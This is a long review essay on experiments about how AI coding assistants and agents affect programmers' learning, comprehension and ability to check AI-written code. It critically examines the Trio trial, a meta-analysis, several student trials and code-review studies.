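Nine participants in the main trial pasted the assistant's code, nine retyped it by hand, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, finds the retyping baffling and calculates that AI users were 25% faster if the retypers are excluded. Excluding slow people from only one group makes the comparison unfair, but few programmers retype code at work, and coding agents make it unnecessary. Participants who retyped the code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

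### Six ways of using the assistant

The averages conceal large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings, noted each question, error and pasted answer, and sorted participants into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegation:** had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| **Progressive reliance:** asked a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
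| **Iterative debugging:** had the assistant check and repair code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| **Generation, then comprehension:** had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| **Code with explanation:** asked for both in the same request | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| **Conceptual inquiry:** asked only about concepts and wrote the code unaided | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups include 24 of the 26 people. Weighted by group size, the average score was 33% for the twelve people in the lower-scoring patterns and 69% for the twelve in the higher-scoring ones, slightly above the control group's average of about 65%.

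The abstract of the paper says that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes", but this compares the more successful half of the AI group with the whole control group, which also had a more successful half. The comparison therefore doesn't show that programmers can use an assistant without harm as long as they ask it to explain. If scores in the AI group follow a bell curve around 51% with the spread calculated above, splitting the group at its median score would give averages of about 34% and 67%. Sorting people by the six patterns separates high scorers from low scorers about as well as sorting them by score would. Either the way people used the assistant made a very large difference in this small sample, or knowledge of the scores influenced where the researchers drew the lines between patterns. The paper doesn't describe any procedure for preventing the scores from influencing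 the sorting.

Participants also chose how to use the assistant. Somebody who already understood asynchronous programming could ask a few good questions about concepts, write the code and do well on the quiz, and she might have done as well with no assistant. Somebody who was lost might have handed over the second task for that reason and then scored poorly. In these cases, prior knowledge or difficulty with the material would produce both the style of use and the score. *When the Scaffold Stays On* therefore treats the average difference between the two groups as a causal effect but the contrast between patterns as only descriptive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that such trials in general randomize what people have in front of them, not how they think. Anthropic also says that the analysis shows no causal link between the patterns and learning. To establish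 one, researchers have to assign the kind of help at random, as some trials with students have done.

The groups would be too small to rank even if participants had been randomly assigned to patterns. Conceptual inquiry (seven people, 65%) scored 26 percentage points higher than delegation (four people, 39%). If scores vary as much within a pattern as they do across all participants, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, the interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 52. The highest score, 86%, comes from two people. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* offers an appealing theory that these two outscored the three who requested code and explanation together because a person who already has the code can ask about specific lines and discover which of her assumptions were wrong. But the theory is based on only five people, as the reviewer more or less concedes.

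Across the AI group, participants who used a larger share of their requests for debugging scored lower (*r* = −0.41, *p* = 0.043) and took longer (*r* = 0.43, *p* = 0.033). The total number of requests had no clear relation to the score. Struggling participants would naturally send more errors to the assistant, so causation could run in either direction here too.

The recordings also show that most participants did more than hand over the work. Of the 25 AI users with recordings, 21 asked for at least one explanation, 16 asked for code, and only four asked for nothing but code. In total, they made 79 requests for explanation and 51 for code. Some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions, which helps explain why the group saved little time. The average effect combines these different habits. Shen and Tamkin suggest that a workplace where everyone delegates might see a larger loss, but that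 is a guess based on the patterns and has the same problems.

### What participants thought they had learned

On a seven-point scale, participants who worked without AI reported learning more than the AI group did. If the assistant had given people a false sense of understanding, the AI group should have reported learning at least as much. The AI group found the tasks easier, but both groups found the quiz about equally hard. Both also reported enjoying the tasks.

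Several people in the AI group also volunteered regrets. One said they had become "lazy" and read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Another felt they still had many gaps in understanding, and a third was surprised to have learned nothing deeper about something as simple as `start_soon`. Only nine people in the AI group and four in the control group left comments, so these remarks don't show how common such experiences were.

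This counts against the simplest account of overconfidence, in which people don't notice that they are learning less. But participants rated their understanding only after spending up to half an hour on a quiz about Trio. They couldn't answer many of the questions, and may have realized from this how little they knew, as people do when they have to explain how a zip works. Programmers don't take a quiz before approving a change at work, so the trial would be better evidence about misplaced confidence if participants had rated their understanding as soon as the code ran.

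The researchers also did not ask participants to predict their scores. Participants in the AI group could have known that they had learned less and still have overestimated their scores by, say, 20 points.

### Objections to the trial

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the two groups were too dissimilar for any conclusion about AI. The reviewer infers from the control group's trouble with syntax that the platform lacked code completion and other everyday aids, and that the trial therefore compared tools with no tools. The reviewer adds that the time limit put more stress on the control group. Stress and poor tools could well explain why control participants needed so much time, but they don't readily explain why the same people scored higher. The objection is stronger if people learn from their errors, because ordinary code completion might then also have prevented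 some of those useful errors, and part of the loss in learning would come from convenience in general. The trial also had no group that got help from a human colleague, so it can't show whether AI help is worse for learning than a colleague who writes the code on request.

Critics object more often to the quiz being given straight after the tasks. Lee, in *Opinionated Read*, regards it as a test of immediate recall and asks what would have happened after a day or a week. Anthropic agrees that the trial doesn't show whether the quiz predicts longer-term skill. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but one related study tested people twice. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 programming students did a coding assignment with AI and 26 did it without. The AI users handed in better code, with an average mark of 0.89 against 0.69. On a quiz about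 the content immediately afterwards, they scored 0.41 and the others 0.53 (*p* = 0.010). The gap was the same 48 hours later. Twelve of the AI users could not recall a single line of the code, compared with one of the others. If professionals resemble these students, the gap in the Trio trial would not have disappeared by the next day, though two days is much shorter than the months a programmer takes to become good at something.

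The whole session took an hour on average. Over a longer period, people who learn less from each task may make up for it by doing more tasks. Goedecke raises this possibility, though he suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand. As a rough check, if the quiz score stands for the amount learned, AI users learned 76% as much per session as the control group (50/65.4), so they would need to do about 31% more tasks to catch up. Finishing in 23 minutes instead of 25 would let them do only 9% more. Those who delegated everything would need to do about 68% more and had time for 28%. The calculation understates the gap in learning, because anyone with some general knowledge could answer a few questions without having learned anything. But an agent that did a day's work in an hour would leave time for many more tasks, which could close the gap if people learned something from each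 one.

Such agents are now common, so some people complain that the trial studied an outdated tool. Anthropic reports in a study of its own users that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Goedecke wonders why researchers funded by Anthropic chose GPT-4o when the company had much better models. The choice may have mattered little for these two tasks, since GPT-4o could solve both completely. The problem also seems to persist in other settings with a newer chat model. The second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), whose title states the finding, gave 349 people a GPT-5 assistant for a series of fraction problems and then took it away. It compared their work on three more problems with that of 318 people who never had the assistant.

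Working with an agent differs more from the trial's chat setup. Shen and Tamkin expect their result to be a lower bound for agents, which require even less of the person, and Anthropic expects a more pronounced effect from products such as its own Claude Code. This is plausible for people who delegate a task and move on to something else. But agents also leave people free to spend that time reading and asking questions, and a chat trial can't show how they will use it. Experiments with agents, such as *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), address this more directly.

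The instruction to work fast is harder to dismiss. Both groups received it, so it can't by itself account for the difference between them. But it may have affected them differently, because only the AI group could hand the work to an assistant. One participant wrote that they spent less time than usual on understanding because of the time limit. Participants received the same pay however much they learned and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. According to Anthropic, they did know that a quiz would follow, which gave them some reason to pay attention. The result therefore applies best to programmers who use an assistant under a deadline and whose employer judges them on finished work, which is a common situation. A programmer with an afternoon set aside to learn a library might use the same assistant quite differently.

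Anthropic sells coding tools, Tamkin works there, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. The main finding runs against the company's commercial interest, so the researchers probably didn't exaggerate the harm to please it. Lee notes in *Opinionated Read*, however, that the assistant ran on a competitor's model. The more hopeful finding about the patterns also suits Anthropic, which offers learning modes in Claude Code and mentions them in its conclusion. The researchers registered their plan and marking scheme before the trial, which limits how much they could adjust afterwards, and published their annotations of the recordings, which lets others re-examine the six patterns. They did not name the platform or publish the assistant's exact instructions, and they printed only sample questions from the quiz, so an independent team could repeat the trial only approximately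 without their help.

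## Trials with students and different kinds of help

The Trio trial tested 52 people on one library with one chat assistant, so the loss it found may be specific to that setting. Most other trials of learning to program with AI have used students. On average they show no clear loss, but their results differ widely, perhaps partly because "AI help" can mean anything from a hint to a finished program.

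### Ten studies pooled

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, searched four databases for studies published between January 2019 and 5 December 2025, too early to include the Trio trial. Their estimate of learning combines the results of the ten studies that compared the exam scores of people who had learned programming with generative AI and people who had learned without it. The 1,069 participants were school pupils and university students, and in all but two of the studies they mostly used OpenAI's models.

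The researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, with a positive value meaning that the AI group scored higher. They then averaged the results with a random-effects model, which allows AI to have a different true effect in each setting. The weight of a study in the average is

1 / (SE² + τ²)

Here SE, the standard error, measures how far chance may have moved a study's result, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. Maier and colleagues estimated τ² at 0.25. A precise study with a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 1/(0.04 + 0.25) = 3.4, and an imprecise one with a standard error of 0.4 gets 2.4. If AI had the same effect in every setting, τ would be zero and the precise study would count four times as much as the imprecise one.

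The pooled effect was g = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. On average, then, learning with AI might raise exam scores moderately, lower them slightly or make no difference.

That interval concerns only the average. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of τ = 0.5, so if they follow a bell curve, about 95% lie within 0.14 ± 2 × 0.5, or between −0.86 and 1.14. AI would then lower exam scores in about 39% of settings. This calculation treats both estimates as exact, though ten studies can't measure the spread very precisely. Still, a null average with this much variation is no evidence that assistants are harmless, because it could also result from assistants harming learning in some courses and helping in others. The average is, however, evidence against the idea that AI generally harms learning as much as it did for the Trio participants.

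The ten studies are of mixed quality. Two raters judged six of the eleven effect sizes (one study supplied two) to be at high or critical risk of bias. The paper is also inconsistent about how many studies assigned people at random. Its text lists four experiments and six quasi-experiments, which compare groups that weren't randomly assigned, but its table of ratings lists six randomized studies and four non-randomized ones.

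### Exams with and without AI

In three of the ten studies, the AI group could also use AI in the exam. Those studies had a pooled effect of 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28). In the seven studies that barred AI from the exam, the effect was −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24).

An exam that one group takes with AI and the other without measures how well students perform with the tool, and gives little evidence about skill formation, which concerns work without it. The three studies also account for most of the pooled gain. They supplied three effect sizes, with a combined result of 0.76, and the other studies supplied eight, with a combined result of −0.06. Weighting these results by the number of effect sizes gives (3 × 0.76 − 8 × 0.06)/11 = 0.16, close to the overall 0.14. The result from the other studies, −0.06, is therefore the best summary of what students learned.

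The size of the gap between the two kinds of exam is less certain. All three studies that allowed AI were at high or critical risk of bias, and no study tested the same students in both kinds of exam. The three may differ from the other seven in teaching, materials or many other ways.

The exam rule accounted for about 45% of the variation in true effects, which leaves a τ of roughly √(0.25 × 0.55) = 0.37. Among exams without AI, true effects would then mostly lie between −0.80 and 0.68. The Trio result, −0.74, is near the bottom of that range. None of the other features Maier and colleagues examined, such as course length or students' level of education, explained any of the remaining variation, though ten studies are too few to rule them out.

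### Beginners with and without an assistant

In a 2023 trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, one of the ten studies, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 studied introductory Python, some with access to Codex, an early OpenAI code generator (not the company's later coding agent of the same name). According to the summary in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, the learners with Codex did significantly better on the coding tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly on retention tests, either immediately or a week later. With 69 people, however, a difference of less than about half a standard deviation would usually not be statistically significant. Learners could also choose how long to spend on a task, so the comparison combines any effect of AI on study time with its effect on how much they learned per minute.

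Two later experiments gave all students the same amount of study time. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) taught basic Python to students in a laboratory at a German university. Most of the students had never used Python. Everyone took a 20-question test, studied for 45 minutes and then took a similar test. The lesson had 24 parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Half the students, chosen at random, could chat with GPT-3.5 during the lesson but not during the tests. Everyone earned one euro for each question they solved on the final test, so they had a financial reason to learn, unlike the Trio participants, who received a flat fee.

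In the first experiment, with 107 students, the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers had not intended. Three weeks later, they ran the experiment again with 69 students who could copy and paste.

| Group | Exercises solved in the lesson | Test before | Test after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pasting, without AI | 15.1 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| No pasting, with AI | 16.3 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
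| Pasting, without AI | 14.3 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Pasting, with AI | 18.0 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

In both experiments the AI group gained slightly more, by a margin that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.376 and *p* = 0.312). If the groups were equal in size, the interval for the difference in gain runs from about −0.7 to 1.9 questions in the first experiment and from −0.9 to 2.5 in the second. A loss as large as the one in the Trio trial would have been more than three questions, well outside both intervals. Even the smallest loss that fits the Trio data, about a fifth of a standard deviation, would be nearly one question here, at the edge of both intervals. Differences in the people, the tool or the set-up probably contributed to the different results.

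One possible explanation is that the German students had a fixed amount of study time, so they could spend any time they saved on further exercises. Those who could paste from the AI solved 26% more exercises than their control group. Everybody in the Trio trial did the same two tasks, so an assistant that saved effort left less to learn from. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students who request solutions cover more topics but understand each one less, and that the two effects cancel out.

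The evidence for a loss of understanding is weaker than the evidence for the extra exercises, and comes from comparing AI users in the two experiments. Those who could paste solved 1.7 more exercises in the lesson, but answered 1.4 fewer test questions after adjusting for the number of exercises solved. This adjustment treats an exercise solved by pasting the same as one a student works out herself. If a student pastes her way through five extra exercises and learns nothing from them, she is compared with someone who learned from all of theirs. She then appears to understand each topic less well, even if she knows exactly as much as she would have without pasting. Without the adjustment, the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

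The same caution applies to the finding that AI harms students with little prior knowledge. Among students who scored low on the first test, those with AI did worse than those without it only after the adjustment for exercises. Without the adjustment, AI changed their final score by 0.04 questions. Students with higher initial scores benefited significantly more from AI than the low scorers, by about 2.5 questions. Research on worked examples suggests that complete solutions mainly help beginners, which makes this result surprising, but even the higher-scoring students in these experiments knew little Python.

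After the final test, Lehmann and colleagues also asked students to rate their learning on a five-point scale. Students with AI rated their learning 0.34 points higher than students without it who had improved by the same amount (*p* = 0.044). This suggests that having AI made the same progress feel larger. It doesn't show that students overestimated their progress in absolute terms, because the points on the scale don't correspond to specific amounts of learning. In the Trio trial, by contrast, the AI group reported learning less.

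*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search and did find that ChatGPT users recalled less. Its ten questions covered both general programming concepts and details of the programs students had just handed in. A student who had pasted in ChatGPT's solution could easily miss the details while knowing the concepts as well as anybody, so some of the gap may reflect poorer comprehension of one program rather than less skill. Students' own accounts fit this explanation, since ChatGPT users considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the web search group.

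Outside programming, one randomized experiment found a clear gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it and 0.21 higher a week later. They also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The Trio trial used the same assistant, GPT-4o, and the same time limit, but its participants were told to work fast, while these students were paid for performance and told to study as they would for a college assignment. The tasks also differ, since a student can learn facts for a test without writing anything, while learning to debug is harder without practice.

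### Answers, hints and a workbench

Some trials randomly assign different kinds of help, so they can test whether one assistant does better than another, which comparing AI with no AI can't show.

In the best-known such trial, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with a plain GPT-4 tutor, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The plain tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The hint version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI. The hints seem to have prevented the loss in exam scores without producing a gain. Lehmann and colleagues point out that giving hints instead of solutions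 may not explain the whole difference, because teachers had designed the hints and the hint version also made fewer errors.

For programming, a team at Tsinghua University compared three kinds of help in *AI Cosmos* (2026), which tests the team's own learning system. All three ran on the same underlying model:

- a plain chat assistant that could supply complete solutions
- a tutor, which used the same chat but withheld complete solutions
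- AI Cosmos, which also withheld them but gave students a workbench where they could write, run and debug code alongside AI agents with different roles

The students, mostly in their first year at university, practised algorithms for programming contests. In each of two sessions they studied one problem with their assistant, tried a second with help if they needed it and solved a third alone. A week later they attempted two new problems. Two experts, who did not know which student had used which system, scored the code and judged whether it correctly implemented the intended algorithm.

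| Kind of help | Average score out of 100 | Problems mastered out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workbench, no complete solutions | 68.0 | 1.11 |
| Plain chat, complete solutions available | 61.5 | 0.76 |
| Tutor chat, no complete solutions | 49.8 | 0.50 |

The three average scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.20). Students with the workbench mastered significantly more problems than those with the tutor (*p* = 0.024), which the paper's abstract emphasizes. But the tutor was the weakest of the three, and the workbench's lead over ordinary chat was small and uncertain, so these results do not show that the workbench is better than ChatGPT.

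Students with the tutor, which withheld solutions, came out 11.7 points below those with plain chat, the opposite of what we would expect if withholding solutions were what mattered. With groups of only 18 and 17 students, however, the interval runs from about 32 points lower to 9 points higher. In the team's other trial, on legal reasoning, students with the tutor gained slightly more than those with plain chat, so the order in programming may be chance. Another possible explanation is that beginners stay stuck when they get neither a solution nor a way to try things out. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a semester-long trial with 329 students that is consistent with this explanation. Students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect. However, the trial counted revisions, which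 don't necessarily reflect learning.

The AI Cosmos trial has further weaknesses. Of 140 recruits, 100 took the first test and only 54 finished and entered the analysis. Some had to leave because they already knew the material, but the kind of help others got may have affected whether they dropped out, since students could advance only by getting full marks on every practice problem. No group worked without AI. The paper also leaves unclear whether students could use AI on the final problems. It presents the results as independent competence, yet suggests that scores in the two chat groups may partly reflect help from the system. This ambiguity is serious because results in the meta-analysis differed between exams with and without AI.

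In *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT* (2024), students who taught programming to a ChatGPT agent later wrote clearer and more readable code than students who learned from online videos. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching, because students who used an ordinary chat assistant might also have done better than those who watched videos.

### The interface and how people use it

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* distinguishes two things that "kind of help" can refer to. The assigned condition (Z) is the interface and settings that people receive, such as hints or complete answers. The realized allocation of cognitive work (A) is the part of the planning, writing, checking and correcting that each person actually does.

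The interface influences this division of work but doesn't determine it. One student with a hint tutor may click through the hints until the last one reveals the answer. Another, whose assistant supplies complete solutions, may do more of the work by writing her own discount function before comparing it with the assistant's.

The copy-and-paste accident in the German laboratory shows that the interface can change how people use AI. AI users sent an average of 4.5 messages when they couldn't paste and 7.7 when they could. Nearly all the extra messages asked for solutions rather than explanations. In the second experiment, students made 42% of their requests for a solution before trying the exercise at all.

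Researchers can change an interface by altering a setting, but they can't control how much students think. If they instruct students to try each problem before asking for help, some will ignore them, so the experiment randomizes the instruction rather than the students' behavior. By the paper's count, three of the experiments it reviews randomized the interface or the type of feedback, and none randomized how people divided the work.

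This makes comparisons between styles of use, including the six patterns in the Trio trial, hard to interpret. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI mainly to explain things kept their advantage a week later, while those who had it write for them did not. But the second group made up only 9% of AI users, about seven people, and they had chosen to work that way. In a trial of an online programming course by Nie and colleagues, which Lehmann and colleagues summarize, offering students an assistant made them less likely to complete the course, yet the few who used it did better on the final exam. The offer was assigned, so it can explain the lower completion rate, but students chose whether to use the assistant, so the better exam results may only mean that keener students tried it.

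Researchers can estimate the effect of how students use an assistant by randomizing its interface, if they make an extra assumption. In an invented example, half the students get an assistant that shows code only after they have submitted an attempt. Of these, 70% make a serious attempt, compared with 40% of those with an ordinary assistant, and their average test score is 6 points higher. If the new interface affects learning only by making more students attempt the problem, the whole difference comes from the extra 30% of students, and a serious attempt raises their scores by an average of 6/0.30 = 20 points. This assumption is demanding because the interface might also annoy students, slow them down or give better explanations, and the 6-point difference would then partly reflect those effects.

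Lehmann and colleagues used ChatGPT's outages in a similar way, in two graduate Python courses with 113 students. Outages change who can use ChatGPT at a given moment for reasons unrelated to the student. They estimated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's mark on every later question by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken literally, ten such answers would lower each later mark by 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with an average mark of 0.95. The marks were for homework, which students could do with ChatGPT, so they don't directly measure what students could do alone.

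A university or employer choosing an assistant mainly needs to know how its interface affects people, given the ways they choose to use it, and a randomized trial can measure that. A programmer who already has an assistant instead wants to know whether she would learn more by writing the code herself and asking only for explanations. The trials so far give plausible reasons to think she would, but none has assigned people to work that way and checked that they did.

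## Experiments on understanding and checking code an AI wrote

The trials with Trio and with students mostly tested what people could do without AI. To approve an agent's work, people also need to understand the particular change. Researchers have begun to measure how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them, and how they look for faults in code that an AI wrote or that they believe an AI wrote.

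### One game, two kinds of AI

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computing students at two American colleges to build a small web game called zic-zac-zoe. Two players take turns placing two symbols on a five-by-five board, and the first to fill a row or column wins. Students had up to 50 minutes and worked in three files: HTML for the page's content, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game's logic.

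The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools, an agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the student's files directly, showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The chatbot had no access to the student's code. It refused to write parts of the game and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, which students had to adapt. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

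The researchers used three scores. Initial accuracy was the share of 15 rules that the finished game satisfied, such as that a player can't overwrite an occupied square. Comprehension was the score on 12 questions that a language model generated from each student's code. Extension accuracy was the share of another 12 rules that the game satisfied after students had spent up to 20 minutes adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for the extension. The researchers had not told students about the questions or the extension in advance.

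Students who used the agent built more accurate games and finished sooner than those who used the chatbot, but they then scored much lower on comprehension (effect size above 0.80, *p* < 0.002). If scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user understood the code better than only about one in five chatbot users. In the extension, the two groups did about equally well.

### What the comprehension questions measured

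Students answered without their files in view. They saw only the snippets that appeared in the questions, of which there were three of each kind:

| What the student had to do | Agent | Chatbot | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the names of functions and other elements in her code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Pick which of two snippets came from her code | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| State the purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
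| Predict what a change to a snippet would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The gap is widest on the second kind of question, which accounts for just over half of the total difference. Both snippets in these questions do the same thing, so even a student who knew exactly what her code did could tell them apart only by remembering the wording. Chatbot users had typed the code themselves, and people remember what they produce better than what they read. Agent users did little better than guessing. Remembering the wording matters less at work, where a programmer can open the file. The first kind of question also tests memory, and together the two kinds account for about two-thirds of the total difference.

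The other two kinds of question come closer to measuring comprehension. On the purpose questions, students had the snippet in front of them, and agent users still scored 23 percentage points lower. This is the trial's best evidence that having an agent write the code reduced comprehension.

Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups' code. One question showed the function `renderBoard` and asked for its main purpose, which is to make the displayed board match the stored one. In the published pair of examples, the chatbot user's function does only this, while the agent user's also updates a status message, so its main purpose is harder to pick out. Agent users averaged about 125 lines of JavaScript and chatbot users 83, partly because the agent users' games met more of the requirements. However, the researchers compared samples of questions from both groups and saw no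 difference in difficulty. Even if longer code explains part of the result, people who use agents at work also have to understand long code.

The groups scored almost the same on predicting the effect of a change, which reviewers have to do all the time. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. Because there were so few students and questions, the interval for the difference is wide, from about 18 points lower to 17 points higher, so a substantial loss remains possible.

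The comparison group also had an AI, so the trial can't show how agent users compare with people who have none. The researchers avoided a group without AI because participants in such groups often use ChatGPT anyway, as many did in the early pilots of the Trio trial. The trial also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of not having written the code. Students given a classmate's finished game might have scored just as low. Agent users also finished sooner and so spent less time with their code, which could explain part of the gap.

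### Extending the game without the agent

According to the paper's abstract, agents harm comprehension and "thus do not prepare users to extend their code". The randomized comparison gives little support for that inference. Students who used the agent scored 3.8 percentage points higher on the extension than those who used the chatbot, with an interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

The researchers argue that this small difference hides two large ones that nearly cancel out. Agent users started from a better game, which helped them, but understood it less well, which hurt them. A statistical model splits the difference into these parts and a remainder:

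0.038 = 0.177 (better initial game) − 0.204 (lower comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else)

In a related analysis, the researchers report that the agent users' advantage in the extension reverses when they adjust for initial accuracy. But initial accuracy depends on which AI a student had. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment, because it compares people who are no longer alike.

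In an invented example, half the students in each group are skilled and half are novices. Everyone with the agent builds a good game, but only the skilled students do with the chatbot. In the extension, skilled students score 90 whichever AI they had, and novices score 70 if they start from a good game and 50 if they start from a poor one. The agent group averages 80 and the chatbot group 70. But if we compare only students who built good games, the agent group still averages 80 while the chatbot group averages 90, because all its remaining members are skilled. The agent now seems to lower scores by 10 points, although it harmed nobody and helped every novice.

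Something like this probably happened in the trial. Students' scores on a 12-question web programming quiz, taken before the task, predicted initial accuracy in the chatbot group but not in the agent group, where nearly everyone did well. Chatbot users with accurate games were therefore likely to be good programmers, while agent users with equally accurate games could have any level of skill. The researchers also adjust for quiz scores, which removes some of the bias, but the multiple-choice quiz measures skill only roughly. The estimated effect of comprehension has a similar weakness. Nobody assigned students to understand their code, so those who did may have extended it well simply because they were better programmers.

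The extension score also depends partly on the first task. Six of the twelve extension rules count as broken if the game can't place symbols or detect a win. A student who didn't get these features working in the first task loses those points unless she also repairs the original game, however well she understands it.

So the trial doesn't show that using an agent left students less able to extend their games. Comprehension may matter less when the starting code is good, or the program may have been small enough for students to make up for what they had missed. A student can read 125 lines of JavaScript in a few minutes, but not 100,000, so an extension task on a program of that size might turn out differently.

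### Skill, habits and preference

Students who did well on the initial quiz understood their code better, whether they used the agent or the chatbot. With the agent, novices handed in games as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well. A teacher or manager therefore couldn't tell novices from experts by the accuracy of the finished program.

Balepur and colleagues also looked for habits associated with low comprehension among the 27 agent users. Twenty-five sometimes pasted the assignment's requirements into the prompt, and such prompts made up 79% of the total. These students averaged 65% on comprehension. Nine students sometimes put their requests in technical terms, such as which HTML tag should hold a message, and averaged 74%. Comprehension also varied with how students reviewed the agent's edits. Six students who let edits go through automatically by sending another prompt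 averaged 62%, while seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%.

These differences fit the idea that people learn less about code when they put less effort into getting it. But the students chose their own habits, most students appear in more than one category, and those who accepted edits file by file had done better on the skill quiz than those who let edits through (71% against 60%). The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They also write that students who copied the requirements had the lowest comprehension, but their table shows a slightly lower average, 64%, for the six who asked the agent to explain the code. In the Trio trial, people who asked for explanations scored among the highest. Six students are too few to contradict that result, and they may have asked because they were already confused, so such comparisons are weak evidence either way.

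Even the students who accepted edits file by file fell short of the chatbot group's average of roughly 84%, which suggests that reviewing edits one at a time is not as good as writing the code.

Agent users noticed that they understood less, and on average rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did. Across both groups, students who gave higher ratings tended to score higher. The students seem to have given these ratings before the comprehension questions, whereas the Trio participants rated their learning after a difficult quiz that could have shown them their gaps. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the Trio result against the idea that an assistant leaves people unaware of what they have missed. The students could still have been overconfident, because ratings can rise with scores even if everyone rates themselves too highly.

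The students still wanted to use agents. On a five-point scale, even the chatbot group rated its preference for using an agent in future tasks at 3.9, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 1.9 for no AI. One agent user rarely reviewed the changes, despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run. A student in the chatbot group asked what the point was of learning all this when the AI could build it. People may therefore approve code they know they don't understand. That was a sensible choice for these students, who were working on a game for extra credit and would never have to maintain it.

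### When the tests pass but the explanation doesn't

Findings about students building a game from scratch may have little bearing on professionals changing a large program that others wrote. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot's coding agent to add features to a web application they had never seen. Sessions lasted up to two and a quarter hours. Afterwards, the developers explained how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Three language models graded the explanations of the solution against the code each developer had submitted, so a developer could not score well by describing how such a feature usually works.

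For eight of the ten participants, performance and understanding were both high or both low. Of the other two, one passed most of the automated tests but could not explain the solution, and one passed few tests but explained the code well. With only ten people, the true share of such mismatches could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the study shows only that they happen. Among the students who built zic-zac-zoe, initial accuracy also added almost nothing to predictions of comprehension. Passing tests are evidence about the code, so an employer who also wants to know whether the developer understands it has to ask her.

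Qiao and colleagues reviewed 380 prompts and the screen recordings, distinguishing requests for the agent to check its own work from checks that developers ran themselves. They sorted the ten developers into four groups by performance and understanding. The group that asked the agent to check its work most often spent the smallest share of its sessions running tests themselves. These developers may have used the agent's checks as a substitute for their own, but a sample of ten can't establish that, and the researchers present the pattern only as a description of their sample. They also had no comparison group working without an agent.

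### Looking for faults

Reviewers need to find faults in code as well as understand it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 participants, most of them students, three small Java programs containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. The researchers had written prompts that led Copilot to make particular kinds of mistake. For example, when asked for code to create a lion in a zoo program, Copilot set the colour of the lion's feathers. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the faults and could use Copilot to help.

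The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. The others often didn't realize it. Those who knew did better at finding and repairing faults, searched the code more and reported a higher mental workload. If people trusted AI-written code too readily, being told this should have made them less careful. However, the informed participants also used Copilot more often during the repairs, so their better results may come partly from extra AI help and not only from closer reading.

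In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software professionals, with seven years' experience on average, review four short Python files from two popular open-source projects. People had written all of the code before the release of Copilot or ChatGPT. To keep the code itself constant, the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and showed the same passages to other participants without the label. An eye tracker recorded how long reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points, since long jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading.

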